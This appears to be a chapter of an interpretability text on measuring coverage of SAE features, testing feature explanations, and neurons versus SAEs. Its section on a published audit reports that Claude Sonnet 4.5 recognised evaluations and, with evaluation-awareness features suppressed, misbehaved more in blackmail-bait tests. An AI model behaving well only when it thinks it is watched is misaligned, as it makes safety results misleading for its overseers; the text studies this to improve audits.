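A feature can pass every test of its label and its effect while accounting for little of what the model does. The *coverage* of a set of interpreted features is how much of the model's behavior they account for, and tests of single features don't measure it.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured coverage on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The SAE had 1,024 features and was trained on activations from 2,000 of the task's own prompts, taken at the last token after most of the model's layers. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature fired far more strongly when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Fifteen of these name features together explained 30.7% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE.

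Munigety concludes that the interpreted features capture a minority of what the activation contains. That is right, but the comparison understates how much they capture. Each name feature fires strongly mainly when its own name is the answer, so most of the 15 were probably barely active on any one prompt, while the full SAE had about 87 features active at a time. Almost a third of the variance is quite a lot for one or two strongly active features per prompt to reproduce.

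Ablating all 15 features left 98.4% of answers correct, which Munigety takes as evidence that the network has redundant pathways. But on a typical prompt, ablating 15 name features has much the same effect as ablating one. Ablating a single feature lowered the right name's lead by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer. If ten such features each affect only their own name's prompts, and all 16 names are equally common, ablating the ten should lower the average lead by about 0.42. Munigety measured a fall of 0.39, from 3.71 to 3.32. So the effects of the ten ablations hardly compounded, and the model kept most of its lead on each prompt because it had lost only one useful feature. There may well be redundant pathways too, but this experiment doesn't show them.

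Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance, because it measures how much an activation changes from one text to another, while importance depends on how later layers respond to the change. In the earlier example, the output ignored feature A's direction and gave feature B's a weight of 3. If A's standard deviation is ten times B's and their directions are at right angles, A accounts for $100/101$, or 99%, of the variance but has no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, where the direction with the most variance barely affected the predictions. Conversely, the 0.3% of variance that Munigety's SAE misses could still matter.

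It is therefore better to measure coverage by the output. We run the model three times: once normally, once with every feature held at its average, and once with only the interpreted features free to take their real values. If $m$ is the right answer's lead in each run, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m_{\text{interpreted}} - m_{\text{average}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{average}}}$$

If the lead is 0.8 in the interpreted run, 0.2 in the average run and 2.0 in the normal run, coverage is $(0.8 - 0.2)/(2.0 - 0.2)$, or a third. Marks and colleagues judged their circuits similarly, and the one they could fully interpret accounted for 21% of the model's performance. Such percentages can't necessarily be added together, because one feature's effect can depend on another.

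Coverage and causal effects can also change with the wording of the prompt. Munigety rewrote the prompts to follow the pattern "After Anna and Paul arrived at the museum, it was Paul who handed a key to". The name features still fired at nearly their usual strength, and still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without it. But ablating them lowered the lead by an average of 0.42, less than half the earlier 0.89. Under the new wording, the features were still reliable for detecting a name but not for suppressing it.

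For names that were not in the SAE's training prompts, none of the ten best name features was the most active. Three other features were the most active instead, each for two to four of the new names. The list of name features therefore partly reflected which names Munigety happened to use.

Among those ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (a correlation of −0.56). With only ten features, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support picking features by how selective they look.

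### Features in a published audit

These standards matter more when an explanation supports a decision about a model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to near-term safety work. This work includes monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning and finding out why a model did something unwanted. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

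An earlier example comes from Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers examined whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its safety results are misleading. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", also fired more often.

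According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features fired on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior", even when the model doesn't mention it. With the features suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

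The claim that the features became more active during training rests on activation readings, and how much it means depends on whether the labels are right. The claim that they influence behaviour needs an intervention. This audit included one, so it already provides stronger evidence than explanations that only list active features.

But suppressing any strong feature might disrupt a model and make it misbehave, so the rise in misbehaviour has to be larger than the rise from suppressing unrelated features by a similar amount. The label "AI safety" is also ambiguous, because a feature that fires on talk of AI safety could represent either the suspicion that a scenario is a test or the norms that such talk is about. Suppressing it might increase misbehaviour in either case, but only the first would mean that the model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested.

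One could test whether the feature responds to an artificial set-up or to the topic of AI safety by using texts that contain only one of them, such as a real conversation about AI safety or an obviously staged exam question about geography. The model comments less on being tested when the feature is suppressed, which supports the view that the feature responds to the set-up. But we would also expect this if suppression made the model less likely to discuss AI safety.

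### Claims that could turn out wrong

Several explanations fit the same evidence about the "AI safety" feature, a problem that Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call underdetermination in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Their position paper argues that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models, alongside tests of their outputs, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

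They illustrate the problem with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender for the doctor. Suppose a neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form, and that in the data under study every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from profession, or it might represent men, in which case the model doesn't have that bias. More data of the same kind can't settle this, and neither can ablation, because ablating the neuron would affect the same sentences under either explanation. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could settle it.

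Lee and colleagues find two other faults in many causal claims about features. Editing a feature often affects several behaviours, so its role remains unclear, and the same edit can work on one input but fail on a similar one. They doubt that steering SAE features is reliable enough to debug a model, partly because the features an SAE learns depend on its training text. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

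They propose requiring a stable causal unit, predictable effects and a stated criterion for failure. Stating the criterion takes little work and would improve most feature explanations. Before running any experiments, someone who proposes that feature F means praise can write down which sentences should turn F off and how far ablating it should lower the model's preference.

A requirement for stable effects is harder to justify if it means that a feature must have the same effect everywhere. The copying features that Hoang and Chatterjee studied promote a different word in each prompt, yet the model depends on them. It would be fairer to require that the explanation predict how the effect varies. "This feature promotes whichever word followed the current one last time" is falsifiable, even though the feature has no fixed effect on any word.

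### Features or neurons?

All of this treats SAE features as the unit of explanation. The original argument for using them was that neurons are too entangled to interpret, but several researchers challenged that argument in late 2026.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover that circuit, now says that no later neuron uses the combination, so the model wasn't storing the car there. On this view, researchers who use an SAE end up studying a second trained model instead of the original.

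Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B are the main evidence that its neurons are readable. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Cammarata estimates, in an essay offered as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which could count as one job or several.

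Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than only what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its automatic description, which covers only when it fires, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off. They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still do unrelated jobs on different occasions.

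In the "John" case, a single neuron has the same mismatch between input description and effect that earlier studies found in SAE features. Neurons may therefore seem to mix unrelated concepts partly because researchers describe them by the inputs that activate them rather than by their effects on the output.

The most detailed measurements come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested these in a way that would suit SAE features too:

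1. Ablate a neuron and measure the damage to the model's predictions.
2. Have a language model predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone.
3. Put the predicted activations in place of the real ones, and measure how much of the damage this undoes.

Where the neurons fired strongly, the descriptions undid 73% of the reversible damage. This is better evidence than a score for predicting activations because it weights errors by how much they affect the model. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but this result is less impressive because the comparison was with random text. It counts as moderate evidence under Lamsiyah and colleagues' scheme, and the "references to coffee" label would probably have passed such a test too.

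Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also reports that, counting the expert that processes every token, the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

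That is a serious obstacle to a complete explanation, but preserving a model's general predictions is a much stricter requirement than explaining one answer. According to the same post, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The totals also cover every layer of a model, so we can't compare them directly with the few hundred features that an SAE uses at one layer.

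Neurons have a clear advantage as evidence because they are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to control for and no risk that a second training objective created the unit. They also need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also still need the other tests, because backup pathways can hide a neuron's effect, and the original interpretability illusion, in BERT, was found partly in single neurons.

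The main argument for keeping SAEs is that they cover parts of a model that have no neurons of their own, such as the residual stream and attention heads. An SAE can describe the accumulated state at a layer in a few dozen or a few hundred terms, and researchers can use the same dictionary to study many different questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues think an SAE is worth the resources it takes mainly when this reusable dictionary helps with discovery or comparison, or when the SAE demonstrably uses fewer resources or is more specific than the alternatives.

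For other purposes, they recommend starting with an ordinary probe to predict a known label, a direction taken straight from the activations to steer the model, and possibly neurons or attention heads to explain one localised computation. In the benchmark they describe for steering a model into a chosen language, a simple difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from the model's activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.
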